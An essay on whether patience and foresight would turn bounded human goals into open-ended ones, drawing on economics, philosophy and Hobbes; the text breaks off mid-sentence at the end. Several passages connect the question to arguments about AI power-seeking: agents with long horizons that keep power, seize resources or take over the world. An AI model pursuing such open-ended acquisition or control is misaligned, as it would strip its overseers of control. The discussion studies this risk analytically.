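# Whether longer planning horizons would turn bounded human goals into open-ended ones

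## The question and its terms

Most people pursue most of their goals only up to a point. Someone who wants a good garden works on it until it is good, then maintains it and spends her spare time on other things. She does not buy her neighbours' land to make it larger or risk her house for a chance at a better garden. One explanation is that she plans over a short span, cares less about later years than about this one, and foresees little of what her work could lead to. If that fully explains her restraint, a gardener who was patient and far-sighted enough would never stop acquiring land and money for the garden's sake. The rival explanation is that she stops because she has what she wanted. In that case, more patience would change what she plants but leave her ambitions roughly the same.

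We cannot tell from an ordinary gardener whether longer planning horizons would make bounded goals open-ended, because she is impatient, short-sighted and easily pleased all at once. It helps to change one of these traits at a time.

### Changing the gardener

A gardener's planning horizon is how far ahead she counts outcomes when she chooses. If she counts only the coming year, she buys plants already in flower and sells her tools in autumn. If she counts fifty years, she plants an oak, builds up the soil and keeps the tools. A longer horizon therefore makes her acquire more and keep it longer. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the same point about artificial agents. Those that care about the long run are more likely to keep whatever power they get, while short-horizon agents tend to give it up once they are done with it. But the gardener's goal is still bounded, because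 keeping a good garden for fifty years takes a finite list of jobs that she can finish.

Suppose next that she plans for ever. She will die, so she sets up a fund to pay other gardeners. If the upkeep costs £1,000 a year and the fund reliably earns 3 percent above inflation, about £33,000 will cover it for ever (1,000 divided by 0.03). An endless horizon therefore need not require endless resources. But this calculation assumes that the return is reliable. Wars, thieves and bad trustees can ruin a fund, and a larger fund, or a second one somewhere else, might always make ruin slightly less likely.

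Pure time preference, also called the discount rate, is the rate at which an agent gives less weight to an outcome only because it comes later. If the gardener's horizon is again fifty years and she stops discounting, a fine garden in year forty matters to her as much as one next summer. She therefore chooses a slow-growing yew hedge over fast-growing privet and accepts some bare years. The change affects when she puts in effort, but it doesn't make her want a second garden.

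Foresight is how well a gardener can predict what her acts will bring about, whatever weight she gives to the future. Perfect foresight could raise or lower her spending. She might see a drought coming in year thirty and dig a pond now, but she would also stop buying plants that the frost was going to kill, and she would need no reserve against surprises. She would know exactly when she had done enough, which if anything would make it easier to stop.

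None of this has changed what the gardener wants. Her goal is bounded, meaning that a finite amount of resources can satisfy it fully, or so nearly that more would add almost nothing. A collector who wants as many gardens as possible has an open-ended goal, one that more resources would always serve appreciably better. *Task goal*, a page about AI design on the forum LessWrong, draws much the same distinction between a "task", which an agent can complete as well as possible with limited effort in a limited region of space and time, and a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible.

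If the collector plans only to the end of December, discounts steeply and predicts badly, she will still take every plot that her credit allows by then. She stops because she runs out of time or credit, not because she thinks she has enough. With a long horizon, it becomes worthwhile for her to spend ten years building a fortune to buy gardens with. More patience therefore leads her to acquire more, on a scale that has no counterpart in the gardener's case.

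The collector's behaviour is maximiser-like, which means acquiring resources without a stopping point or staking everything on a higher expected total. Staking everything has very little to do with time. If gardens have linear value for the collector, twice as many are worth exactly twice as much to her. Someone then offers her a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling her holdings and a 49 percent chance of losing them all. She accepts because the bet raises her expected total by 2 percent. After ten such bets in a row, she has about one chance in 840 of owning anything. All ten could take place in one afternoon, so her discount rate would not affect her choices. The gardener, who has one good garden and no use for a second, would turn down the first bet however patient she was.

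The words "almost nothing" in the definition of a bounded goal create a complication, because an agent might keep working for a tiny gain. *Task goal* uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a broomstick has to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick always picks whatever makes success most probable. It can never be certain that the cauldron is full, since its eyes or memory might be faulty, so one more bucket always raises the probability slightly. It keeps adding water and floods the workshop, even though its goal looked bounded. People rarely act like this. Checking the roses for the ninth time takes time away from dinner, and many people satisfice anyway, meaning they accept an option that is good enough without seeking the best. A bounded goal therefore yields a stopping point only in combination with something else, such as competing wants or a willingness to accept a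 good enough result.

### The same distinctions in a formula

Economists usually write choices over time in the form that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, the discounted-utility model:

$$U_t=\sum_{k=0}^{T-t}\left(\frac{1}{1+\delta}\right)^{k}u(c_{t+k})$$

Here $c$ is what the person consumes in a given period (for the gardener, the garden she has that year), $u$ is the value she gets from it, $\delta$ is her pure time preference, and $T$ is her planning horizon, the last period she counts. The shape of $u$ represents what she wants and whether she can have enough of it. Foresight, which determines how accurately she estimates future $c$, does not appear in the formula. Each of these can change while the others stay the same.

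The model is useful here for distinguishing ideas, but much less useful for describing people. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed the evidence in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* and concluded that nearly every assumption in the model fails in at least some situations. Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that individuals behave as the model describes.

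Horizon and discounting need separate names because someone with a much shorter horizon can still give the future more total weight. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a good garden fifty years from now counts for 23 percent as much as one today, and a good garden two hundred years from now counts for about a quarter of one percent. The weights of all years from now to eternity add up to only about 34. Someone who looks just fifty years ahead but does not discount gives those years a total weight of 50.

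If both limits are removed, the total becomes infinite. The garden can only be so good in any one year, but the number of years is unlimited, so there might always be something to gain by making the garden last longer. Of all the changes to the gardener, removing both limits gives the most support to the idea that patience could turn a bounded goal into an open-ended one. Greaves (2017) notes a further difficulty in *Discounting for Public Policy*, a survey of how societies should weigh future benefits. Undiscounted sums over infinite time may fail to converge, and then they no longer rank one plan above another.

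People have many reasons for caring less about later outcomes, and pure time preference is only one of them. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for all such reasons and keep "time preference" for the preference for having utility sooner. They cite the Scottish economist John Rae, who wrote in 1834 that sailors and soldiers are spendthrifts, and that people who live lavishly in unhealthy climates turn frugal when they move somewhere healthier. Rae's explanation was that the people who moved were more likely to live to enjoy their savings, not that their time preference had changed.

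### Diminishing marginal utility

Another reason to care less about a later pound is that one may be richer by then. Diminishing marginal utility means that each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. Curvature, written η (eta), measures how fast this happens as consumption rises. If the gardener now spends £1,000 a year and η = 1, an extra pound would be worth half as much to her at £2,000 and a quarter as much at £4,000. If η = 2, it would be worth a quarter as much at £2,000 and a sixteenth as much at £4,000. (Marginal utility is proportional to $c^{-\eta}$, and the collector's linear value is the case η = 0.) These values are roughly realistic. Among the estimates that Greaves collects, people's insurance choices imply an η between 2 and 4, and British tax data from the late 1990s imply 1.3 to 1.4. In both cases the next pound still adds something, so diminishing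 marginal utility slows the pursuit of more without automatically ending it.

It is easy to mistake this effect for impatience. The standard formula for the rate at which an extra pound of consumption loses weight with delay, known as the Ramsey equation, is

$$r=\delta+\eta g$$

where $g$ is the yearly growth of consumption. Take someone with no pure time preference at all (δ = 0) whose consumption grows by 2 percent a year. She discounts later pounds at 2 percent a year if η = 1 and at 4 percent if η = 2. An observer who saw only her choices about money might call her impatient, when all she has done is notice that she will need the money less. The American economist Irving Fisher handled the problem by looking at how a person trades this year against next year when consumption is the same in both, because there the effect of growing richer drops out. Much of the evidence on how people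 save needs the same care. A person who declines to put more aside may be discounting the future, or she may expect to have enough.

### The argument and the rival view

With these terms, the argument under test has three premises.

1. People show restraint: they mostly acquire resources up to a point and then stop, and they seldom stake everything on a larger total.
2. This restraint comes from discounting, short planning horizons and poor foresight.
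3. Take those away, and the pursuit has no stopping point.

If all three are true, patient and far-sighted people would behave like maximisers.

The first premise is true of most people. Well-regarded economists have held views like the second. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk held that people form an incomplete picture of their future wants, especially the remote ones, and Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective". As Frederick and colleagues present them, both were explaining why people give too little weight to later pleasures and needs. Someone without this defect would provide properly for her old age. The third premise is that she would also want to provide for it without limit, but that does not follow from her seeing the future clearly.

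The argument also depends on what "comes from" means in the second premise. If it means "comes partly from", the premise is very plausible, since the fifty-year gardener does acquire more than the one-year gardener. But then something else may still hold her back once the limits on her patience and foresight are gone, which casts doubt on the third premise. The argument succeeds only if no other restraint is strong enough to hold her back by itself.

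The rival view finds such a restraint in the wants themselves, holding that most of what people want is bounded and stays bounded when the horizon lengthens. The gardener's case suggests this, except for the gardener who plans forever and does not discount the future. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a more general objection. It grants that some human wants can be satisfied (a diver who has enough oxygen stops thinking about it), but argues that others, such as wealth or making the world better, are much harder to satisfy, and that a single insatiable want makes the whole set insatiable. If this is correct, the great majority of wants could be bounded and still not set a limit.

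### Where the question comes up

Economists and philosophers face this question when they ask whether anyone should discount utility at all. Greaves reports that many authors, going back to Henry Sidgwick and Frank Ramsey, thought the value of a benefit cannot depend on its date. A standard reply is that a society that acted on this view would have to save an intolerable share of its income. This reply is probably the closest argument in economics to the third premise. The question also bears on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and especially on strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future matter most in the most important choices. Its adherents have set out to lengthen their planning horizons.

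The same question has come up in the debate over whether advanced AI would be dangerous. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed short-term goals among the gaps in the argument that superhuman AI systems would take control of the world. She argued that an agent has reason to alter the universe drastically only if it values very distant outcomes enough relative to near ones. Someone who cares most about winning her current timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly notes that an agent that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from taking over the world if that takes longer than five minutes. Both points make a long horizon necessary for large-scale acquisition, but the third premise requires the much stronger claim that a long horizon, together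 with patience and foresight, is sufficient for it.

Grace added that humans "seem to discount the future a lot" in their ordinary decisions, since they have goals years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead. This is an observation about planning horizons, and discounting is only one possible explanation for it. People may have no goals for the year 2126 because they discount the future, will be dead by then, cannot predict anything that far off, or want nothing from that year. Grace was suggesting that there may be limited economic reason to train AI systems with very long-term goals, and that point hardly depends on which explanation is right. Her remark leaves open what humans would do if they did not discount.

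## Limited foresight or limited wants

Someone may stop at "good enough" because she suspects that something better is available but finds it too much trouble to look for, or because she sees the better thing clearly and does not want it. Better foresight should weaken the first reason for stopping, but not necessarily the second.

### When looking further costs too much

The American economist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of the first reason in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economic theory assumed that people could list every option, predict the result of each and rank the results. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in situations of any complexity. He proposed that they often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, go through their options one at a time, and take the first satisfactory one. He called the dividing line the aspiration level, and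 economists came to call the habit satisficing.

Chess shows how much work the habit saves. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best move, he cut this to fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried. He also suggested that a player could fix a planning horizon and judge how good the position will be at that point, which makes a short horizon another way to cope with poor foresight.

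Simon's other example is a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. One objection is that any rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon answered that the seller may never face both prices at once, because offers arrive in sequence and he must accept or reject each one before seeing the next. A fully informed seller would set his lowest acceptable price each day at what he could expect to get, on average, by holding out and choosing well from then on.

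Suppose a man selling his house gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $15,000 or $25,000, and must accept whatever he is offered on the last day. With one day still to come, waiting is worth $20,000 on average, so he should refuse $15,000. With two days to come it is worth $22,500, and with three, $23,750. A longer horizon makes him hold out for more, but he has only one house to sell and no buyer will pay more than $25,000. Better foresight moves him towards the best offer available without making him acquire things endlessly.

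Two of Simon's remarks give the argument under test somewhat more support. He thought people's aspiration levels rise when they find satisfactory options easily. A person with excellent foresight would find them very easily, so her standards might rise after every success. However, Simon called the principle vague and gave no reason to think the rise would continue forever. He also reported an informal trial with students and friends, in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, at odds they could not compute. They disliked that option and tried to invent safer ones. If the missing odds put them off, better foresight might make people more willing to risk a great deal, but he does not report trying the problem with known odds.

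### Declining what is free

In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, the philosopher Michael Slote (1985) described a kind of restraint that comes from contentment rather than from a wish to save the time or effort of looking further. For example, you might be at your desk in mid-afternoon, neither hungry nor full after a good lunch, with a refrigerator of free snacks next to you. You know that you would enjoy a candy bar, and you are not dieting or worried about spoiling your dinner. You may still leave the refrigerator shut because you are fine as you are.

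Simon's satisficer would not turn down the candy bar, as the person at the desk does. Slote quotes a later paper in which Simon wrote that a firm with several options above its aspiration level will choose the best of those it knows about, and the person at the desk knows about the candy bar.

Slote changed the house sale to make the same point. The seller's agent has received a firm bid that the seller considers good enough. The buyer is happy to wait a few days for an answer, believing the seller is out of town, so the seller could safely wait to see whether anyone offers more. In Slote's telling, he accepts at once because he has no interest in doing better. He isn't anxious about losing the buyer, and he isn't so rich that diminishing marginal utility has made the extra money practically meaningless to him.

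In a third example, with larger stakes, a fairy-tale hero is granted one wish and asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. He could have asked for more and would admit that more would make him better off, yet readers don't usually think him foolish.

Slote argues that these people can turn something down while still seeing it as good for them, because what a person wants and what is good for her can differ. We accept this about self-sacrifice, where someone knowingly gives up her own good for another person's sake. He sees no reason to rule it out when she gives something up because she already has enough.

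If this describes real people, a longer horizon changes little, because the wish already covers the hero's whole life. If comfort costs £30,000 a year and his money earns the same 3 percent as the gardener's fund, he needs about £693,000 to fund forty years of comfort, £906,000 to fund eighty, and £1 million to fund it forever. He needs more money if he plans for longer, but the standard of living he wants stays the same.

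Better foresight might lead him to take less. In a footnote, Slote considers a moderate seller who has firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 at the same time. He allows that this seller may well take the $90,000, because in ordinary life he can never be sure he won't need the extra $10,000. The wish for lifelong comfort removes that doubt. Poor foresight therefore gives moderate people a reason to acquire more than they would otherwise want, while it has the opposite effect on Simon's seller.

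The effect of a longer planning horizon depends largely on how a moderate person decides what is enough. She might use an absolute standard, such as a comfortable home, or a comparative one, such as four-fifths of the best result she could get. If patience and foresight raise the largest fortune she could make from £1 million to £20 million, the comparative standard rises from £800,000 to £16 million, while the absolute standard does not change. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* finds the absolute form very attractive for subjective values such as happiness, and cites the afternoon snack as an example. But when Slote extends his view to morality, he uses a comparative standard, on which an act can be right if its results are close enough to the best the agent could have achieved. Someone who applied that standard over a very long horizon might have to do much more.

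### Whether it makes sense to prefer less

The philosopher Philip Pettit replied in 1984 to an earlier paper by Slote. As Slote reports the objection, the hero has a reason to choose moderate wealth, because it is good enough, but no reason to choose it over great wealth, so his choice is irrational. Slote answered that people often choose rationally between equally good options without any reason to prefer one. He also argued that a moderate person does have a reason, since great wealth is much more than she needs, although this reason will not appeal to someone who always wants the most.

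David Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, agreed with Pettit on the central point. Suppose you receive offers of $200,000 and $210,000 for your house at the same time, both are satisfactory, and you prefer the larger. You cannot justify taking the smaller one by pointing out that it is satisfactory, because the larger one is too. This seems right, and it also rules out Slote's first answer, since the two offers are not equally good. But Schmidtz leaves room for a version of the second answer. A person could choose the more modest option because she happens to prefer modesty, in which case the two options differ in a way that matters to her.

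The moral version of satisficing faces a separate difficulty. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), Ben Bradley examines several forms of the view that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. He objects that each would permit someone to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. If rescuing nine swimmers out of ten counts as good enough, for example, a bystander might be allowed to hold back the lifeguard who is about to reach the tenth. The objection has little force against moderate wants for oneself, since leaving a candy bar in the refrigerator wrongs nobody, but it suggests that stopping at "enough" is harder to defend when the goal is other people's welfare.

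Chris Tucker (2016) argues in *How to think about satisficing* that defenders and critics of satisficing have often been discussing different people. Defenders tend to describe someone who aims at the best but lets another consideration outweigh it. Critics attack the idea of someone who rejects the better option because the good-enough one already gives her what she really wants. Only the second person has limited wants in the sense that matters here.

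These disputes are mostly about whether moderation is rational, while the argument examined here is about how people would behave if they were patient and far-sighted. Pettit's objection becomes relevant if we also assume these people are perfectly rational. Even then, it implies only that they should take a better option when one is available, not that they should spend their lives looking for one.

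### One pursuit and a whole life

Schmidtz also offers a middle position, which explains much everyday restraint without assuming that people forecast badly or want little. He distinguishes a local optimum, where one part of a life goes as well as possible, from a global optimum, where the whole life does. Someone who kept looking until she found the best possible house would have less time for her children, health and work. She does better overall if she sets a limit, such as a month of searching or the first house with enough rooms. Moving is also expensive, so she has to stay in a house for some time before the move pays for itself.

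He similarly separates satisficing, which is a way of pursuing a goal, from moderation, which concerns how much one wants. A person determined to be a millionaire by thirty may accept the first satisfactory route to it, while someone who wants only a small cottage may search hard for the best one. An optimiser can therefore have a bounded goal. If a moderate set of goods is enough to satisfy her fully, she can pursue the best life for herself and still stop acquiring things.

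A longer planning horizon can make a goal worth more effort. Someone who expects to live in a house for fifty years instead of five has more reason to search for a better one. But planning further ahead does not give her more hours in the week, and her other pursuits still need those hours. If she actually lived much longer, she would have more time to perfect each part of her life, though whether she ever ran out of things worth perfecting would depend on her wants.

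Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock. An immortal owns a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves so quickly that, whatever day he plans to drink it, he would do better to wait one more. If he always takes the better option, he never drinks it. Schmidtz thinks a rational person would pick a date, since drinking the wine on any date beats never drinking it. The example shows that with an endless horizon there may be no best option, so even a determined optimiser needs a stopping rule. It cannot show that patience creates an open-ended value, because that value is built into the example.

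### How a patient person can look impatient

Poor foresight can also make a perfectly patient person act as though she discounted the future. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) shows this with a model of someone who gives a benefit the same weight whenever it comes but has to guess how large later benefits will be.

She guesses by imagining them. If a benefit $t$ years away is really worth $u_t$, her imagination supplies the estimate

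$$s_t=u_t+\varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is a random error. The estimate is right on average, but the variance of the error, $\sigma^2_{\varepsilon_t}$, grows as the benefit gets further away. She also knows from experience what benefits of this kind tend to be worth. Their average is $\mu$ and their variance is $\sigma^2_u$. This is her prior, the belief she holds before she imagines the particular case. If both the errors and the benefits follow a normal distribution, her best guess is

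$$\mu+D(t)\,(s_t-\mu),\qquad D(t)=\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2_{\varepsilon_t}/\sigma^2_u}$$

If her imagination is exact, $D(t)$ is 1 and she relies on it completely. If its errors vary as much as the benefits do, $D(t)$ is one half and her guess falls midway between what she imagines and the average. As the errors grow, her guess moves closer to the average.

Now let the variance of the error grow in proportion to the delay, so that it equals $\sigma^2_\varepsilon t$. The formula becomes

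$$D(t)=\frac{1}{1+\alpha t},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{\sigma^2_u}$$

If α = 0.1 and the average is zero, a benefit really worth 3 seems to her, on average, to be worth 3 if it comes today, 1.5 if it comes in ten years and 0.75 if it comes in thirty. Gabaix and Laibson call $D(t)$ the as-if discount function because a researcher who studied her choices and assumed that she could foresee everything would conclude that she discounts the future according to $D(t)$.

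She would also seem to change her mind. Offered a benefit worth 2 today or one worth 3 in ten years, she will on average value the later one at 1.5 and take the 2. If both benefits are thirty years further off, her average estimates are 0.5 and 0.6, and she will more often choose the later one. Her choice changes only when her information improves, so she does not have the self-control problem to which psychologists and economists often attribute such reversals, and she would not pay to restrict her later choices.

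When the average is not zero, better foresight can make some benefits less attractive. Gabaix and Laibson work through a case in which the average is 1 and α is again 0.1. These are the average estimates for three benefits with different true values:

| True value | Today | In 10 years | In 30 years | In 90 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
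| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Suppose the first row is a decent pension and the second is a larger house that she would barely use. From thirty years away, she values the pension at half its true worth and the house at almost twice. With perfect foresight, she would save more for the pension and lose much of her interest in the house. The third row could be a luxury that looks mildly pleasant from thirty years away but that she would come to regret.

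Some of the evidence fits the model well. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10 percent a second in an abstract task on a screen, but showed very little discounting when the task resembled foraging. Their patience is very unlikely to have changed that much between tasks, so most of the apparent impatience probably came from not understanding the first one. People with higher scores on intelligence tests also tend to discount less, although that could have other causes. The two economists expect poor foresight to operate alongside real impatience.

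Their model makes the argument's second premise more plausible by showing how short-sightedness alone could hold people back. It supports the third premise much less. Without the errors, a person would be patient and see the true value of every benefit, but what she did next would still depend on those values.

### When foresight is free and the gain is certain

The paper *We Are Optimizers* describes a choice very close to one where a person knows at no cost what each option would bring, and the better option is certain, immediate and free of work or side effects. Moe is selling his house and has five firm offers, each 20 percent higher than the one before. He knows all about the offers in advance, there is no delay between them, and their value to him is exactly proportional to price. If the lowest offer is $100,000, the top two are $172,800 and $207,360.

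Simon's seller takes $207,360, because he accepted less only when he could not see what was coming. The patient person in Gabaix and Laibson's model does the same, since without errors she no longer shades her estimates. Schmidtz's optimiser also takes it, unless she prefers modesty for its own sake. Slote's moderate seller might stop at $172,800, provided his foresight also covers his own later needs, so that he has no reason to keep a reserve.

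If Moe refused the top offer, that would be good evidence of limited wants, because neither impatience nor poor foresight could explain it. He gives up nothing by accepting, so accepting would show only that he still had some use for more than $172,800. He might be unwilling to work an extra month for the next 20 percent, let alone risk the house for it. To find out whether his wants are open-ended, we would have to ask him to give up something small for each further gain and keep offering more. The gardener might give up an evening for a second garden that came with its own staff, and perhaps five minutes for a third. The collector, who values each additional garden equally, would give up as much for the hundredth as for the first.

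Ordinary life seldom offers such choices. Better options usually take time or effort, so a person who passes one up may only be protecting her other pursuits. Future needs are uncertain, so a person who takes extra money may only be insuring herself. Slote concedes that even a modest wish may come from fear of offending whoever grants it or of being spoiled by riches. Gains that really are free and certain tend to be small, and someone who declines a candy bar might still accept a fortune.

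A thought experiment can rule out these complications, but they may still influence readers' judgments. Schmidtz points out that turning down a satisfactory offer in a real housing market is risky. When we read that Slote's seller risks nothing by waiting and still find it sensible of him to accept at once, we may be applying caution learned from real sales.

Another approach is to improve people's foresight and see whether they change course. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study by Liebman and Luttmer (2015), in which older American workers learned about the benefits of claiming their state pension later. A year later, early retirement was four percentage points lower. Apparently, at least some of them would have retired early because they lacked this information. But the study concerned when people retire and claim a pension, and someone who waits for a larger pension may still want only enough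 to live on.

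## Whether planning for security has an end

A person who wants only enough to live on still has to make sure that it lasts, because her savings could run out or someone could take them. If adding to them always makes her a little safer, she might keep acquiring more for as long as she plans ahead, even though she wants little. This is the oldest argument that foresight makes bounded goals open-ended, and it applies even if she does not want luxury, fame or wealth for its own sake.

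### Aristotle and Hobbes

In the *Politics*, Aristotle describes wealth as a stock of tools for running a household or a state, and he thought that acquiring it had a natural limit. No craft needs an endless number of tools, and a household needs only so much food and equipment for a good life. Trade for money has no such limit, because the trader aims at money and can always get more of it. Householders accumulate money too. He thought they did so because they confused the two activities, which both use money, and because many of them cared more about staying alive than about living well. Some come to believe that they must keep increasing their fortune, or at least never lose any of it.

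On this view, people need only as many tools as the tools' purpose requires. Thomas Hobbes denied that life has a final purpose. In the chapter "Of the Difference of Manners" in *Leviathan* (1651), he describes happiness as continual movement from one desire to the next. He concludes that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death".

His argument has four steps.

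1. People go on having desires for as long as they live.
2. They want to secure the satisfaction of their future desires as well as their present ones.
3. This takes power, which Hobbes defines as a person's present means of obtaining some future good.
4. Nobody can secure the power he already has without acquiring more.

Hobbes says that this can apply even to a man who would be content with moderate power.

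People keep having desires, but those desires need not grow. Someone who wants dinner tonight will want dinner tomorrow, and her dinners in thirty years may cost no more than they do now. Hobbes gives the example of kings, who develop new desires once they have secured their thrones. Some want fame from new conquests, others ease and pleasure, and others admiration for their skill in an art. Only the would-be conqueror clearly needs a larger army. Hobbes also says that a love of ease disposes people to obey a common power, which means giving up some of their own power.

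The planning horizon bears on the wish to secure future desires. Hobbes's next chapter, *Of Religion*, contrasts people with animals, which have little or no foresight and enjoy their daily food and ease. He compares the over-provident man to Prometheus, chained to a mountain with a wide view while an eagle ate his liver. Fear of death, poverty or some other calamity gnaws at such a man all day, and he rests only in sleep. But Hobbes also says that this fear accompanies people's ignorance of causes, as if they were in the dark. Such a man has a long planning horizon but poor foresight. With better foresight, he would know which calamities were coming and could prepare only for those. He would still have death to fear, but storing up more goods would not prevent it.

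The claim that security always takes more power is the weakest step. Hobbes defends it in *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, where he imagines life without government. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting or finding allies, so anyone who builds a comfortable farm can expect others to join forces and take it. Defense alone does not work for long, because some people enjoy conquest and pursue it beyond what their safety requires. Those who would be happy "within modest bounds" therefore have to expand as well. But Hobbes thinks it reasonable for a man to subdue others until he sees no other power great enough to endanger him, which gives the pursuit of security a stopping point, though possibly a distant one.

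Whether everyone can stop depends on what makes them feel safe. Suppose two neighbours start with 100 men each, and each feels safe only with 10 percent more men than the other. One recruits until he has 110, the other responds by recruiting until he has 121, and after twenty moves the larger force has 673 men. They never finish, although each wants only to be left alone. If each instead feels safe as long as he is no more than 10 percent weaker, both can stop at 100. Hobbes comes closer to this easier standard in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, where he says that a group is large enough when its enemy's advantage is not conspicuous enough to tempt him to attack.

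Hobbes gives his remedy in the same chapter. If people hand over their strength to one ruler or assembly, this common power can protect them from foreigners and from each other, so that they can "nourish themselves and live contentedly". In a state that works, a person with the same desires and planning horizon as before can keep what she has without acquiring more. Hobbes also says that people accept the restraints of government because they foresee a safer and more contented life. Foresight can therefore lead people to give up power as well as to seek it.

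A common power does not remove every need for precaution. Hobbes points out that people lock their doors and chests even where they know there are laws and armed officers, though a lock is a modest and finite expense. A more serious difficulty is that states have no common power above them. Hobbes compares their rulers to gladiators facing each other, and says that cities and kingdoms enlarge their territory for safety. His argument therefore applies better to states than to people who live under one.

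### Keynes and the man who never eats his jam

John Maynard Keynes thought that looking ahead could become a kind of vice. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he describes the "purposive" man, who cares more about the remote results of his actions than about their own quality or immediate effects. Such a man loves his cat's kittens rather than his cat, and then the kittens' kittens rather than the kittens, so what he values is always in the future.

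Keynes illustrates this with a scene from the children's novel *Sylvie and Bruno*. A tailor calls to collect a bill that has been doubling every year and now stands at £2,000. The Professor, who owes the money, suggests that the tailor wait another year, when the bill will have reached £4,000. The tailor agrees, and the Professor expects him to keep agreeing until he dies.

Removing pure time preference would not turn anyone into the purposive man. A person who does not discount gives today's jam as much weight as tomorrow's, while the purposive man gives today's jam less, as though he had a negative discount rate. The tailor also fails to foresee that he will never collect. Like the immortal with the bottle of ever-improving wine, he would do better to pick a date. If he needed £100,000 to retire on, he would have enough after six years, when the bill reached £128,000. But he has no use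 for the money in mind. He doubts that he would care to be a king, and he waits because the sum sounds large.

Keynes did not think most people would remain like this. He divided human needs into absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, and relative needs, which we feel only if satisfying them makes us superior to others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living, but that absolute needs might soon be satisfied, in the sense that people would prefer to spend their remaining energy on other things. Assuming no important wars and no important growth in population, he predicted that the economic problem might be solved within a hundred years, and suggested a fifteen-hour working week to share out the remaining work.

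Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls Keynes's forecast of abundance and leisure "far off the mark". But people may work long hours to keep up with their neighbours, to protect themselves against bad luck, or because they like their jobs. The failed forecast does not separate these reasons, so it does not show that absolute needs are insatiable.

### What a lasting income costs

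The gardener's fund, which could keep a garden going for ever, is one case of a general formula. The capital needed to pay an income of $y$ at the end of each year for $T$ years, at an interest rate of $r$, is

$$A(T)=\frac{y}{r}\left(1-\frac{1}{(1+r)^T}\right)$$

As $T$ grows, the term in brackets approaches 1 and the cost approaches $y/r$. For an income of £50,000 a year, after inflation, the capital needed is:

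| Certain return | Ten years | A hundred years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | £427,000 | £1.58 million | £1.67 million |
| 1% | £474,000 | £3.15 million | £5 million |
| 0% | £500,000 | £5 million | No finite sum |

At a 3 percent return, extending the income from a hundred years to forever costs only about £87,000 more, which is less than two years' income. A pound needed in year 101 costs about 5 pence today, and pounds needed later cost even less. This depends on the return, because at zero interest each extra year costs as much as the last.

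A person's wants also have to grow more slowly than her capital can. Suppose she wants to keep pace with neighbours whose incomes rise by 2 percent a year, which is a relative need in Keynes's sense. The cost of doing so for ever is $y/(r-g)$, where $g$ is the growth rate, so at a 3 percent return she needs £5 million. If the neighbours' incomes rise by 3 percent a year, no finite sum is enough, and her want is open-ended because she needs more each year without limit.

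### When danger and luck enter

Suppose a family needs one barn of grain to survive a bad year, but each barn has a 1 in 200 chance of burning down in any year. The family refills any burnt barn after the next harvest. If it keeps two barns in different villages, it loses both in the same year only about once in 40,000 years. If it adds a third barn in another village, it loses all three in the same year about once in 8 million years. A family that plans for a century therefore has almost no use for the third barn.

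A family that plans for ever, by contrast, has to keep adding barns to have a good chance of never losing everything, because any fixed number will eventually burn in the same year. This accumulation for the sake of security is endless, but it can be very slow. If the family starts with two barns and adds one each century, the chance that it ever loses them all is only about 1 in 400. The calculation assumes that the fires are unrelated, so the extra barns would not help against an army that burned every village.

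Luck creates a similar need for reserves. Suppose a woman earns either £40,000 or £60,000 a year, with equal chances, and wants to spend £50,000 every year. She earns no interest and cannot borrow. Her savings rise or fall by £10,000 a year. The typical gap between her total earnings and her total spending is about £100,000 after a hundred years and £1 million after ten thousand. A long enough run of bad luck will exhaust any reserve she starts with.

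*Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty* (Chamberlain and Wilson, 2000) describes an earlier proof by the economist Schechtman that makes this precise. Of these results, it comes closest to proving Hobbes right. Schechtman considered someone who does not discount the future, earns no interest and cannot borrow. As her planning horizon lengthens, her spending settles at her average income while her wealth grows without bound. She never spends this growing wealth and needs it only as a reserve.

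The answer changes if the woman's savings earn a guaranteed 3 percent a year. At worst, she earns £40,000 every year and needs another £10,000 from her savings, which a fund of about £333,000 will provide for ever. If £50,000 a year satisfies her fully, she can stop saving once her fund reaches that size.

Chamberlain and Wilson studied a consumer who lives for ever, discounts the future at a constant rate and faces a limit on borrowing. Her goal counts as bounded because she discounts the future and the value she gets from consumption in any one year has a ceiling. Each extra pound takes her slightly closer to that ceiling, but no income takes her all the way. For example, if consuming $c$ is worth $c/(c+10{,}000)$, then £90,000 a year gives her 90 percent of the maximum and £990,000 gives her 99 percent.

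With a constant interest rate, they show that her consumption behaves as follows in the long run:

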